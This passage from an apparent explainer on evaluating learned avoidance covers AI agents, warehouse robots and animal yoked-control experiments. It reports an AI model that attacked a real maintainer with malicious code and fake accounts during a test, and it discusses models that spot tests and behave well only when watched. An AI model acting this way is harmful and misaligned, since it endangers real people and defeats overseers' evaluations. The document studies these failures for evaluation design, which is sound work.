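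But general caution cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 completed 28.7% of the permitted tasks and acted unsafely in 0.5% of the forbidden ones, even though the permitted tasks looked more dangerous. If it had been equally cautious with and without permission, the two rates would have been about the same. The difference of about 28 percentage points is only a rough equivalent of d, because completing a task and taking an unsafe action are different measures. For Kimi K3, which was just as safe, the difference is 58 points, so its behaviour seems to depend more on what it has permission to do.

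An agent can have a large difference and still be unsafe. The uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B has a difference of about 57 points, compared with 35 for the ordinary version, so its behaviour depends on permission. But it acted unsafely in a third of the forbidden tasks, which is far too often.

An agent may also fail a permitted task because it lacks the ability to do it. SmolLM3-3B handled only 2.6% of all 4,000 tasks properly, so its 4.6% on the risky-looking ones probably has little to do with caution. The ordinary permitted tasks serve as the control. If an agent can do the work when it is described calmly but fails when the description is alarming, the alarming language must be stopping it.

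The overall results alone show that alarming language affected Claude Opus 4.8. It handled 80.3% of tasks properly across the four versions, where safely refusing a forbidden task can count as handling it properly. Even if it handled every forbidden task properly, it must have completed at least 81% of the ordinary permitted tasks to reach that average. It completed only 40.4% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, so alarming language lowered its completion rate by at least 40 percentage points. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives a minimum of 35% on ordinary tasks, so inability could explain much more of its poor performance on the risky-looking ones.

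Another experiment suggests that inability was not GPT-5.5's main problem. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model to rewrite an agent's reasoning just before each action, correcting both needless refusals and plans to do harm. With this help, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, twice as many as before. Its safety on disguised harm stayed at 99.5%, but its safety across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

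These figures rely on automated scoring. Human reviewers' scores were within one point of the automated scores in 91.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 96.7% for safety. But the scale runs only from 0 to 3 and the pass mark is 2, so a disagreement of one point can turn a pass into a fail.

### Telling a model that its target is real

An agent may enter a danger because it mistakes the danger for something harmless. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it get information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model attacked a real software project on the internet, though nobody was harmed. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer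 into accepting the code.

During the test, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access:

1. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the malicious code and had it summarise its work so far, as it does on long tasks when its memory fills up.
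2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary, while a simulator produced the results of its actions. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.
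4. They separately asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the limits of the test.

The additions changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in 25 out of 25 runs, counting runs where it only prepared for the next step. The estimate of d for the reality of the victim is therefore zero.

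When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 pieces of information, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so it was reading the summary and was able to stop. The prohibition greatly reduced attacks but didn't reliably prevent them, while the facts that made the attack harmful had almost no effect.

The situation also did not force every model to attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

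Mythos 5 often justified the attack with cues that did not distinguish a real person from a simulated one. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of simulation in 90% of its answers, although many real programmers keep such a file. In 12% of answers, it cited dates in 2026 as a sign of simulation, although it was 2026. The researchers found no similarly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, and they suspect that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

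Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which a cue was wrong. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. An agent that relies on being told it is in a simulation will be dangerous whenever that information is false.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently because it detects a test, and this can bias the results in either direction. If it treats its target as simulated, it may do things it would not do to a real person, in which case the results overstate the danger. The results can also overstate its restraint, because a model may behave better than usual when there are signs that someone is checking its conduct.

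Järviniemi and colleagues found both kinds of recognition when they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But in 89% of runs, Astra's reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate might be lower against real targets.

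Opus 5.5 is difficult to judge because Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less but also raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would behave as intended, much more often. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of runs. The later models may have become safer or better at spotting tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed to the drop in attacks.

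A counterfactual test does not solve this problem, even if the model recognises both versions as tests equally often. Suppose a model does everything asked of it in ordinary use, permitted or not, but avoids forbidden actions whenever it suspects a test. When tested, it will complete the permitted version and refuse the forbidden one, just like a model that always respects the boundary. The estimate of d will then be accurate only for tests.

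The change itself can also reveal that the agent is being tested. An email that states three times that its recipient is a real person may look more suspicious than one that mentions the recipient's employer. Testers can reduce this risk by putting the decisive fact in an ordinary place, such as an address or an access list, and including an equally prominent but harmless fact in the other version.

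Making the test more realistic also helps. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. The models could not reliably distinguish records of these tests from records of real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage. In later tests, neither of two newer models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, began any sabotage on its own, but UK AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

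Testers can also compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. If the model avoids the danger only in the first group, its avoidance probably depends on recognising the test. If it avoids the danger equally often in both, that is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

A warehouse robot can have a similar problem even if it cannot recognise a test. If an engineer stands beside the oil in every staged trial, the robot may be avoiding the engineer rather than the oil. The engineer should therefore stand in the same place in trials with a dry floor.

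## Comparing agents with different training histories

A robot that drives round oil but across a dry patch is responding to the oil. It may do so only because a programmer wrote a rule about dark patches. To find out whether the robot learned to avoid oil by experiencing the danger, a tester has to compare robots with different training histories. Psychologists faced this problem first, because animals already have reflexes and preferences when they enter the laboratory.

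### The yoked control

Comparing animals that got shocks for entering a place with animals that got no shocks is not enough to show learned avoidance, because shocks change behaviour even when the animal can do nothing about them. Shocks may make a rat jumpy or leave it frozen in a corner, and either could change how often it enters the place.

A yoked control pairs animals to test whether the shocks alone could explain avoidance. One animal, the master, can prevent or end the shocks by what it does. Its yoked partner receives the same shocks at the same times, whatever it does. If masters avoid the danger and their partners don't, the shocks alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

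*Persistently Increased Expression of PKMzeta and Unbiased Gene Expression Profiles Identify Hippocampal Molecular Traces* (Han, Grau‐Perales and colleagues, 2026) used this design with mice on a rotating circular arena. The 17 trained mice received mild shocks in one 60-degree sector. Each of the 17 yoked mice received the same sequence of shocks as its trained partner, wherever it was in the arena. The table compares the groups using the F statistic, the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. If the groups do not differ, F should be around 1.

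| Measure | Before training, no shocks | First three training trials | Test after training, no shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrances to the sector | 0.07 | 199 | 50 |
| Time before first entrance | 1.5 | 16 | 16 |
| Share of time in the sector | 1.2 | 367 | 52 |

The groups started out alike. In training and on the final test, the trained mice entered the sector less often, took longer to enter it and spent less time there, with p below 0.001 for every measure. The p-values for training overstate the evidence somewhat, because the analysis treats three trials by the same mouse as independent. The final test has only one trial per mouse, and the differences are still large. Lower activity doesn't explain the differences on that test, since a combined measure of locomotion was almost identical in the two groups (p = 0.99).

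A yoked animal may still learn a good deal about the danger. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024) trained rats to press a lever for food, then played a tone that ended with a shock. Master rats could avoid the shock by stepping onto a platform, but had to stop pressing for food to do so. Their yoked partners heard the same tones and received the same shocks, but could do nothing to prevent them. In two of three experiments, both groups froze much more during the tone on the second day, with no clear difference between them. The yoked rats had apparently learned that the tone meant a shock.

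The yoked mice received shocks all over the arena, so no sector was more dangerous than the rest. Unlike their partners, they had no control over the shocks and no information about where shocks happened. Either control or information could teach an animal to avoid a place, and the comparison does not separate their effects. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether avoidance came from experience of the danger.

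### Borderline evidence from earthworms

Researchers have claimed since 1912 that earthworms can learn which way to turn in a T-shaped maze. *Escape and avoidance learning in the earthworm Eisenia hortensis* (Wilson, Ferrara and colleagues, 2014) recounts how that claim was discredited in 1975, when experimenters used a new maze for every trial and the worms chose correctly at about the rate expected by chance. Worms in earlier experiments had probably been following trails of mucus.

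Wilson and colleagues tried a different task with 18 pairs of worms. A master worm felt a vibration for 30 seconds, followed by a bright light, which earthworms dislike. If it crawled past three pegs during the vibration, the light never came on. If it crawled past them during the light, the light went off. Each master had 12 trials. Its partner received the same number of vibrations and lights, and each light lasted as long as the master's had.

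Masters were more likely than their partners to crawl far enough during the vibration (p = 0.054) and during the light (p = 0.046). Both results are weak, and about equally so, although only the second passes the usual 0.05 threshold. Thirteen of the 18 masters also increased their share of escapes in the second half of the session more than their partners did. Wilson and colleagues report p = 0.0245 for this comparison, which matches a one-sided test with one tied pair left out. A two-sided test would give 0.049.

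The experiment also has a weakness that testing more worms would not fix. The masters' vibrations came just before a light, while the partners' vibrations and lights came separately, 90 seconds apart. Wilson and colleagues accept that the masters may have crawled during the vibration because it had become associated with light, not because crawling had kept the light off. This kind of learning, called Pavlovian conditioning, is also how dogs learn to salivate at the sound of a bell. The explanation applies less to the escape result, because both worms in a pair were responding to the light itself.

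### Goldfish that improved without shocks

Goldfish in a water-filled shuttle box appeared to learn, over several days, to swim over a low hurdle when a light signalled a shock. A 1971 study by Steiner included fish that received neither light nor shock, and they also crossed the hurdle more and more often. Malcolm (1979), in *Avoidance Behavior of Goldfish in Shuttleboxes*, calls this a pseudo-learning effect. Until the last two of Steiner's eight sessions, the fish that got no shocks crossed more often than those that could avoid shocks by crossing.

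Malcolm repeated the observation with 36 goldfish over six sessions of 50 minutes. Crossings again rose from session to session, and the fish crossed more in the light than in the dark. The length of the tank made no difference.

In *Goldfish Avoidance Acquisition*, Zerbolio and Wickstra found that the choice of control group could hide improvement that did not depend on shocks. Fish that only saw the light improved significantly over days, and so did fish for which time merely passed. Fish that received lights and shocks at separate times did not improve. An experimenter who used only that last group as a control would have concluded that the trained fish had learned from the shocks. Zerbolio and Wickstra suggest that the fish may have been swimming away from the light because it came on suddenly.

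Behaviour can also drift the other way. Malcolm cites an experiment in which rats had access to a lever that did nothing, and their average number of presses fell from 58.6 to 12.8 over six daily sessions. If the lever had delivered shocks, an experimenter without a comparison group could have mistaken this loss of interest for learned avoidance. Similarly, a warehouse robot that is still learning its task may meet the oil less often as its routes get shorter, even without penalties. Experimenters can measure this drift with a task-only robot.

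Even a clear difference between an animal and its yoked partner may not show what the animal learned. In Zerbolio and Wickstra's *Passive Avoidance in Goldfish*, fish that were shocked for crossing the hurdle crossed much less than their partners, but they seemed to have learned to stay put in the tank generally rather than specifically when the signal was on. A tester therefore needs both the yoked comparison, to find the source of the avoidance, and the counterfactual test, to find what the animal is avoiding.

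### Church's objection

In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church argued that yoking is biased in favour of the master. Animals differ in how strongly a shock affects them. The master's behaviour determines the shocks that both animals receive, so the number and timing of the shocks suit the master's sensitivity rather than its partner's. Random differences between animals can then produce a consistent difference between the groups, even if no animal learns anything.

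Suppose a shock makes a rat run by reflex on later trials. A sensitive rat runs on the next nine trials, and an insensitive rat runs on only the next one. A master gets a shock whenever it fails to run, so a sensitive master gets one every ten trials and an insensitive master gets one every two. Half the rats are sensitive, and the experimenter pairs the rats at random.

| Master | Partner | Master runs on | Partner runs on |
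|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Sensitive | 90% of trials | 90% of trials |
| Sensitive | Insensitive | 90% | 10% |
| Insensitive | Sensitive | 50% | 100% |
| Insensitive | Insensitive | 50% | 50% |
| Average | | 70% | 62.5% |

The masters run more often on average than their partners, although every rat follows a fixed reflex. The difference comes entirely from the mismatched pairs. An insensitive partner of a sensitive master gets far too few shocks to keep it running. A sensitive partner of an insensitive master gets far more than it needs, but it can't run on more than 100% of trials, so the extra shocks don't offset the running lost in the other pairs. A larger experiment would only make this spurious difference more statistically significant.

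One reply is to reduce the mismatch. In *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, Cormier (1974) tried several ways of doing so with 228 rabbits, in a task where blinking could prevent a shock. Cormier matched rabbits before pairing them, gave masters more than one partner, had rabbits take both roles, and yoked rabbits to their own records. The results supported Church, and Cormier concluded that the difference between masters and partners in this task was due to bias. Cormier suspected the same of other published results.

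Malcolm's experiments with goldfish had a different result. After a fish had learned to avoid shocks by crossing the hurdle, Malcolm kept shocking it at the same rate but made the shocks equally likely whether or not it crossed. Each fish served as its own control, which removes differences in sensitivity between fish. Across experiments with 9 and 26 fish, the fish crossed most often when crossing prevented shocks and less often when it made no difference. A reflex of the kind in the table would make a fish more likely to cross on the trial after a shock, but this did not happen.

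The bias is real in at least one task but does not fully explain the results in another. How much it matters depends on which behaviour the experimenter measures. Church's objection is strongest when the measured response is one that shocks provoke anyway, such as blinking or running. It is harder to see how differences in sensitivity could make mice wait before entering one particular sector in a test without shocks.

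### The truly random control

Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, found a related fault in experiments where one event signals another, such as a tone followed by a shock. Experimenters often compared animals that received tones and shocks close together with animals that received them far apart. But the second group also learns from the tones, because a tone that is never closely followed by a shock signals safety.

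An experiment with dogs supports this. The dogs had learned to keep responding to postpone shocks. Some then heard tones with no shocks, and others received tones and shocks at separate times. When the tones later came on while the dogs were postponing shocks, the first group responded about as much as before, but the second group responded substantially less, as though the tones had made them less afraid.

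Rescorla's remedy is the truly random control, in which tones and shocks occur independently. A shock will sometimes follow a tone by coincidence, but the tone gives no information about when shocks will come. What matters on this view is the contingency, which depends on how likely the shock is with the tone and how likely it is without. For the robot, a simple version is

C = P(penalty | robot enters the oil) − P(penalty | robot stays out)

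In ordinary training C is 1, because the robot gets a penalty whenever it enters oil and never otherwise. With random penalties C is 0. If the robot got penalties only while it stayed out, C would be negative, and the robot would have a reason to seek out oil.

Rescorla used another group of dogs to test a possible objection to the random control, that its chance coincidences teach the animal to expect shocks. Half the dogs received tones and shocks at random. The other half received the same treatment, except that shocks came only in the 30 seconds after a tone. The second half therefore had at least as many tones followed by shocks as the first, but no shocks at other times. Later, the tones that had predicted shocks made the dogs respond more often to postpone shocks, while the random tones had little effect, so the coincidences alone had not taught the dogs to fear the tone.

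Rescorla warns that a single coincidence may have a larger effect when there are only a few shocks. A robot that receives three random penalties and happens to be in the oil for one of them may learn to avoid oil. The tester should calculate C from the log of each run instead of assuming that it was zero.

The random control also shows a limitation of yoking. Yoking ensures that two animals get the same number of penalties at the same times, but the partner's penalties may still be related to its own behaviour, because two animals on the same schedule may fall into a similar rhythm. In the earthworm experiment, the vibrations and lights came at separate times, so the partners may have learned that no light would follow a vibration for a while. That would have given them less reason to crawl, which could account for part of the small difference between the groups.

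### Three copies of the same robot

Because software can be copied, a tester can train three copies of one robot under different conditions. The first copy gets a penalty whenever it enters the oil. The second gets the same penalties at the same times, whatever it is doing. The third, a task-only robot, gets no penalties. After training, the tester turns off learning in all three and compares how often each crosses the patch when it is oily and when it is dry.

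| Penalties for entering | Same penalties at unrelated times | No penalties | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids only the oil | Crosses both | Crosses both | Penalties for entering taught the robot to avoid oil |
| Avoids only the oil | Avoids only the oil | Avoids only the oil | The task, a programmer or earlier training produced the avoidance |
| Avoids both | Avoids both | Crosses both | Penalties made the robots inactive or generally cautious |
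| Avoids only the oil | Avoids only the oil | Crosses both | The "unrelated" penalties often coincided with the oil |

Copies largely remove the differences that worried Church. They can have the same network, starting parameters and learning rate, so no robot begins with a greater sensitivity to penalties. The tester can also easily give each master twenty partners. Unlike a rabbit, a robot can even be restored to its exact starting state and trained again with the penalties from its own first run.

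But the comparison fails if the copies are too alike. Suppose both robots also have the same random seed, the number that determines all their random choices, and train on the same simulated floor. They will make the same moves at the same time, so when the first robot drives into the oil, so does the second. Both get the penalty for the same action, make the same update, and continue to move identically. The yoked robot has then had exactly the same training as its partner, so the result in the fourth row of the table is guaranteed.

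Different seeds make the robots take different paths, though perhaps not different enough. If every trip begins in the bay and the oil is about 80 steps away, both robots will tend to be near the oil around step 80, when the penalties also arrive. The tester can remove this correlation by moving the second robot's oil, shuffling the penalties among different times in a trip, or using Rescorla's method of giving them at random at the same average rate.

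Even well-made copies differ in other ways. A penalty's effect depends on what the robot was doing when it received the penalty, and after a few thousand updates two robots with the same starting parameters can behave quite differently. Random penalties also interfere with learning the task. A robot that loses 100 points at unpredictable moments may deliver fewer goods than its partner, and so have fewer chances to cross the patch. The tester should therefore compare crossings of the oil with crossings of the dry patch within each robot, and check that all three robots can still do the job.

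As with task-only robots, one training run is not enough, so the tester needs several sets of copies. If the penalties made no difference, a master would be equally likely to avoid oil more or less than its partner. The chance of six independently trained pairs all differing in the same direction would then be 1 in 32.

Copies of a language model usually all start from the same pre-trained model, which may already avoid the danger, so comparing them measures only what the penalties added. If the copies trained with and without penalties avoid the danger equally, they may still have learned to avoid it, but the tester would have to look for the source earlier in training.

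### Learning from another agent's experience

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to a carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and its movement carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked used sight to guide their movements normally, but the passengers did not.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of deep reinforcement learning agents on Atari games. The active agent played and learned from its own play. The passive agent never chose a move in training, but learned from the active agent's experience, using the same examples in the same order. The two agents had the same design and differed in their random starting parameters. In most games, the passive agent played far worse after training.

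This "tandem" design is yoked in a different sense from the mouse experiment. A yoked mouse makes its own movements but gets shocks unrelated to them, whereas the passive agent gets accurate information about which actions led to which rewards but has no opportunity to act. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute its poor performance mainly to training a neural network on data fixed by another agent's behaviour. The passive agent may overrate a move that the active agent seldom makes. An active agent with the same mistaken estimate would try the move, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but the passive agent cannot. The gap between the agents narrowed considerably when the passive agent could also learn from a modest share of its own play.

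Two robots can have the same record of penalties and still differ in what they have learned. Suppose a passive robot trains on the log of an active robot that hit the oil ten times. If the passive robot later drives into the oil, the log may still have contained enough information to prevent it. The passive robot's failure therefore does not show that the active robot's avoidance had some source other than the penalties.

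### Withdrawing the penalty

Behaviour during training can look like learning even when it isn't. An animal that gets a shock each time it enters a place will leave quickly every time, whether or not it remembers anything. A test without penalties shows whether the animal still avoids the place.

Minoli, Cano and colleagues (2018) made this comparison with blood-feeding kissing bugs in *Learning Spatial Aversion Is Sensory-Specific in the Hematophagous Insect Rhodnius prolixus*. Each bug walked for four minutes in a small arena whose two halves differed in one respect, such as a rough or smooth floor. For each of six such differences, the experimenters tested 30 untrained bugs, 30 bugs trained by punishment in one half, and 30 yoked controls. The yoked controls showed the same preferences as the untrained bugs in every case.

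Untrained bugs had no preference between rough and smooth floors. Trained bugs avoided the rough half while they were punished there and continued to avoid it afterwards, so they had learned. Untrained bugs preferred a warm wall, which resembles the skin of an animal they could feed on. Trained bugs avoided the warm half during punishment but preferred it again as soon as punishment stopped. With one odour, the effect of training also disappeared when punishment stopped. A tester who observed only the training would have concluded that the bugs had learned in both the warmth and odour tests.

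Learned avoidance can persist long after the penalty stops. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues returned four trained mice to the arena a month after training, with the shocks off. The mice took 90 seconds on average to enter the sector, compared with 5 seconds for four untrained mice. Although the trained mice were not shocked on that first visit, they made their second an average of 254 seconds into the test, compared with 26 seconds for the untrained mice.

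However, switching the penalty off removes both the link between the behaviour and the penalty and any general effect of receiving penalties, such as nervousness. Rescorla recommends keeping the shocks but making them random, so that only the link disappears. Malcolm's goldfish crossed the hurdle less under this treatment, even though the shocks continued.

### Reversing which region is dangerous

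A more demanding test is to move the danger and let the agent keep learning. Han and colleagues did this with nine of their trained mice. On the first trial after the move, these mice entered the newly dangerous sector more often than the other trained mice entered the old one. Within the next two trials, they were avoiding the new sector as well as the others avoided the old one. Their avoidance had moved with the shocks, which no fixed feature of the mice or the arena could explain.

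Malcolm reversed the rule instead of the place, so goldfish that had prevented shocks by crossing the hurdle now got shocks for crossing. They crossed less in this phase than in any other. If shocks merely made goldfish more active, as some researchers had proposed, the fish should not have crossed so little.

For the warehouse robot, the tester would resume training with a penalty for driving across a different kind of patch, such as blue paint, and no penalty for oil. A robot that learns from consequences should start to avoid blue paint after a few penalties, but it often won't go back to driving across oil.

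### Why avoidance persists after the danger has gone

An agent can learn that a place has become dangerous by going there once. It also has to go there to learn that the place has become safe, but avoidance stops it from going.

Suppose that after ten penalties, the robot's table of values lists driving across the patch at −65. The tester then removes the penalty, so crossing is now really worth 10, while the detour is worth 4. If each harmless crossing closes a tenth of the gap to the true value, the estimate passes 4 after 24 crossings. But the robot now crosses only when it happens to explore in the right place. If it does so on one trip in 500, it will need about 12,000 trips to find out that the patch is safe, and if it has stopped exploring, it will never find out.

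Persistent avoidance therefore does not show whether the robot learned to avoid the patch or is following an innate behaviour or fixed route, since it would persist in either case. The tester can tell these apart by making the robot cross the harmless patch, for instance by blocking the detour for 24 trips and then reopening it. A robot that learned from penalties and is still learning should then take the short way. One that returns to the detour may be following a fixed rule, or it may need more than 24 harmless crossings.

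Whether an agent keeps avoiding also depends on what it gives up by doing so. When López-Moraga and colleagues stopped the shocks but left the platform in place, their rats used it significantly less after a single session. The researchers had expected avoidance to persist, because animals in earlier studies often went on avoiding long after the shocks had ended, particularly if they could still use the response that had kept them safe. A rat on the platform earned no food, which gave it a reason to step off, and stepping off was the only way to discover that the tone had become harmless. In one of the two experiments, however, avoidance at the end of this phase was not significantly lower than at the end of training.

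A tester can vary the length of the robot's detour in the same way. If the detour adds two seconds to a trip, the robot may keep taking it for years after somebody has cleaned up the oil. If it adds two minutes, the robot has much more to gain from trying the short aisle. Any test of whether avoidance follows the danger should therefore record what the agent gives up by avoiding the danger and how many times it has met the danger since the danger changed.

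## A complete test worked through with numbers

Suppose the warehouse has five robots, and each has made 1,000 trips without touching the oil. All the results for these robots are invented for illustration.

- The indifferent robot does not respond to oil at all.
- The idle robot barely leaves the loading bay.
- The place robot has memorised one spot on the floor and steers round it.
- The shine robot steers round anything shiny.
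- The spill robot has learned to avoid spills.

The names are for the reader's convenience. The tester has five identical logs and doesn't know which robot is which.

### Decisions before the first trip

The tester first writes down what counts as an entry (any wheel touches the oil) and what counts as a delivery (the crate is on the right shelf within four minutes). Without such definitions, observers can disagree about whether a robot succeeded. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two thought the robot had failed and the third thought it had succeeded.

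The tester then fixes the number of trips at 20 per robot in each set-up. Testing five robots instead of one makes a false result by chance more likely, so the tester divides the usual 5% threshold by five and requires a p-value below 1%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same adjustment, called a Bonferroni correction, to compare several robot policies.

If a result narrowly misses the threshold, the tester can't run a few more trips and repeat the same calculation. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, point out that this is p-hacking, which makes false positives more likely. Their sequential test lets a tester check the results after every trial and stop early, and it needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods. A tester who wants to check results along the way should choose such a test at the start.

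Every robot starts twice from each of the same ten arrangements of position, load and lighting. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that two shirt-folding policies always succeeded from three starting arrangements and mostly failed from another, so testing each policy from different starts could have created a false difference between them. Conditions can also change without anyone noticing. One of their policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but after the laboratory was reorganised it succeeded in none of eight runs from the same starts.

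The tester measures the baseline again in every set-up, mixes runs of the different robots within each session, and hides from the scorer which robot is running. For the baseline, the tester trains 20 task-only policies separately and runs each once in every staged set-up.

### Ordinary trips

On the usual route, the 20 task-only policies make 1,000 trips in total, 50 each, and enter the oil twice. The five robots make 1,000 trips each and never enter it. A robot indifferent to the oil would still have a 13.5% chance of such a record, and directly comparing two entries with none gives a p-value of 0.25. So the ordinary trips do not rule out any explanation for any of the robots.

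### The short route crosses the oil

The tester moves the start and the goal so that the straight line between them crosses the oil, with room to pass on either side. The task-only policies now enter the oil in 8 of 20 trips. The indifferent robot enters in 7 of 20, and the other four robots never enter.

Fisher's exact test shows how surprising it is to have no entries when the baseline has eight. The two sets of trips contain 40 trips and 8 entries in total. If a robot were no different from the baseline, any 8 of the 40 trips would be equally likely to contain the entries. The probability that all 8 would fall among the 20 baseline trips is

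C(20, 8) / C(40, 8) = 125,970 / 76,904,685 ≈ 0.0016

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trips from n. This one-sided p-value is well below the 1% threshold, so chance is a poor explanation for the four robots that stayed out.

If the tester knew the chance rate was exactly 40%, the probability of 20 clean trips would be 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. Fisher's test gives weaker evidence because 20 trips give only a rough estimate of the chance rate. If the task-only policies had entered six times instead of eight, the p-value would have been 0.0101, just over the threshold.

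For the indifferent robot, the same test gives a p-value of 0.5. It avoided the oil for 1,000 trips because it was lucky and its usual route seldom went near the patch.

### Which robots did the job

On those same 20 trips, the place robot made 18 deliveries, and the shine and spill robots made 19 each. The idle robot made none and came within reach of the oil only once. No entries in one exposure is compatible with an entry rate of up to 95%.

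The tester should report that the idle robot's avoidance is still untested. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, argue that evaluators should refuse to give a score when a system has not produced enough relevant behaviour. In their simulation, they checked whether a method could detect faults in different parts of a policy. They declined to score 17 of 72 cases because the policy had used those parts too little, and they included the refusals in their results.

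### Moving, removing and imitating the oil

The tester next moves the oil eight metres along the same line, with the same room to pass. The task-only policies enter it in 7 of 20 trips, and the place robot in 9 of 20. The place robot steers round the old spot and then drives into the oil. It still makes 17 deliveries, so moving the oil has not caused a general failure at the task. The shine and spill robots again have no entries, which gives each a p-value of 0.0042 against the new baseline.

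The tester then cleans up the oil and counts how often each robot crosses the original spot. The shine robot crosses it in 9 of 20 trips and the spill robot in 8, so neither follows a fixed line that happens to miss it. The spill robot's estimated d, the difference between its crossing rates on dry and oily floor, is 8/20 − 0/20 = 0.4. The place robot's estimated d is 0, because it avoids the spot even when the floor is clean.

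Since the robots used the same starts in both set-ups, the tester can also compare matched trips using McNemar's test (*Physical AI*, 2026). The spill robot crossed only on the dry floor in eight pairs, and only on the oily floor in none. If oil made no difference, the chance that all eight would go this way is 1 in 256, or 0.0039.

Finally, the tester covers the original spot with a sheet of glossy plastic that gives as much grip as the bare floor. The task-only policies cross it in 9 of 20 trips and the spill robot in 7, but the shine robot never does. The spill robot must be responding to something that the oil has and the plastic lacks. That could be low grip, colour or an irregular edge, and the tester would need to repeat the test with disguised oil to find out.

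The shine robot has avoided the oil just as reliably as the spill robot, but it would probably drive into a spill that had been dulled by dust. It would also waste time going round freshly polished floor.

### The yoked comparison

A robot with a programmed rule to go round slippery patches could have produced all the results so far. Without a yoked comparison, the tester can claim that the spill robot responds to spills, but not that penalties for entering oil taught it to do so.

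The tester runs each robot's training program from eight new sets of starting parameters. From each set, the tester trains the same three kinds of copy as before (penalised for entering oil, yoked and task-only), with different random choices.

The simplest method is to train the penalised copy first, log its penalties, and replay them to its yoked partner. López-Moraga and colleagues did much the same with rats. The animals that could avoid shocks trained a day before their yoked partners.

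After training, each copy makes 20 trips with the oil in its new position and 20 with that spot clean. The spill robot's copies have these totals:

| Copies | Entered the oil | Crossed the clean spot |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for entering | 4 of 160 | 63 of 160 |
| Same penalties at unrelated times | 59 of 160 | 62 of 160 |
| No penalties | 61 of 160 | 64 of 160 |

The penalised copy has a higher d than its yoked partner in all eight pairs. If the link between entries and penalties made no difference, the chance of eight results in the same direction would be 2 in 256, or 0.0078. Treating the 160 trips as independent would give a far smaller p-value, but a misleading one, because all 20 trips by one copy depend on the same training run.

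Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied the same principle to pairs of copies of a small language model. In each pair, one copy earned rewards mainly for a particular sequence of two answers, and its partner received the same rewards whatever it answered. Over eight pairs, the first copies gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 attempts, and their partners gave it in 634.

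Schulz mainly wanted to know which copies would later learn a new task faster. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned faster. Schulz counted this as eight observations, with a p-value of 0.0078. But all eight pairs had started from the same trained model, so the effect might have been peculiar to that model. Schulz therefore repeated the comparison from eight more starting models and got the same result. This is why the warehouse tester uses eight sets of starting parameters.

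Schulz also trained copies with no reward signal, and they later learned about as fast as the yoked copies. The advantage therefore came mostly from rewards that followed the answers, not from unrelated rewards impairing the yoked copies' learning. The task-only copies provide the same check in the warehouse. They enter the oil about as often as the yoked copies, so unrelated penalties have not made the yoked copies more likely to enter it.

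The idle robot's penalised and yoked copies both stay in the bay, while its task-only copies make deliveries normally. Penalties of any kind therefore appear to have stopped this robot from working.

A result from language models shows why it is worth checking whether training with penalties caused any improvement that followed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Two other model families improved little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers disagree about the cause. Someone who had trained Qwen only with rewards for correct answers could easily have credited those rewards with the whole improvement.

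The yoked comparison provides evidence about a training program rather than about one robot's past. If nobody can repeat the training, the tester should claim only that the robot responds to spills. That may be enough for a manager who doesn't mind whether the robot learned the response from a penalty or was programmed with it.

### Every result in one table

The last column shows which explanation each test rules out for a robot that passes it.

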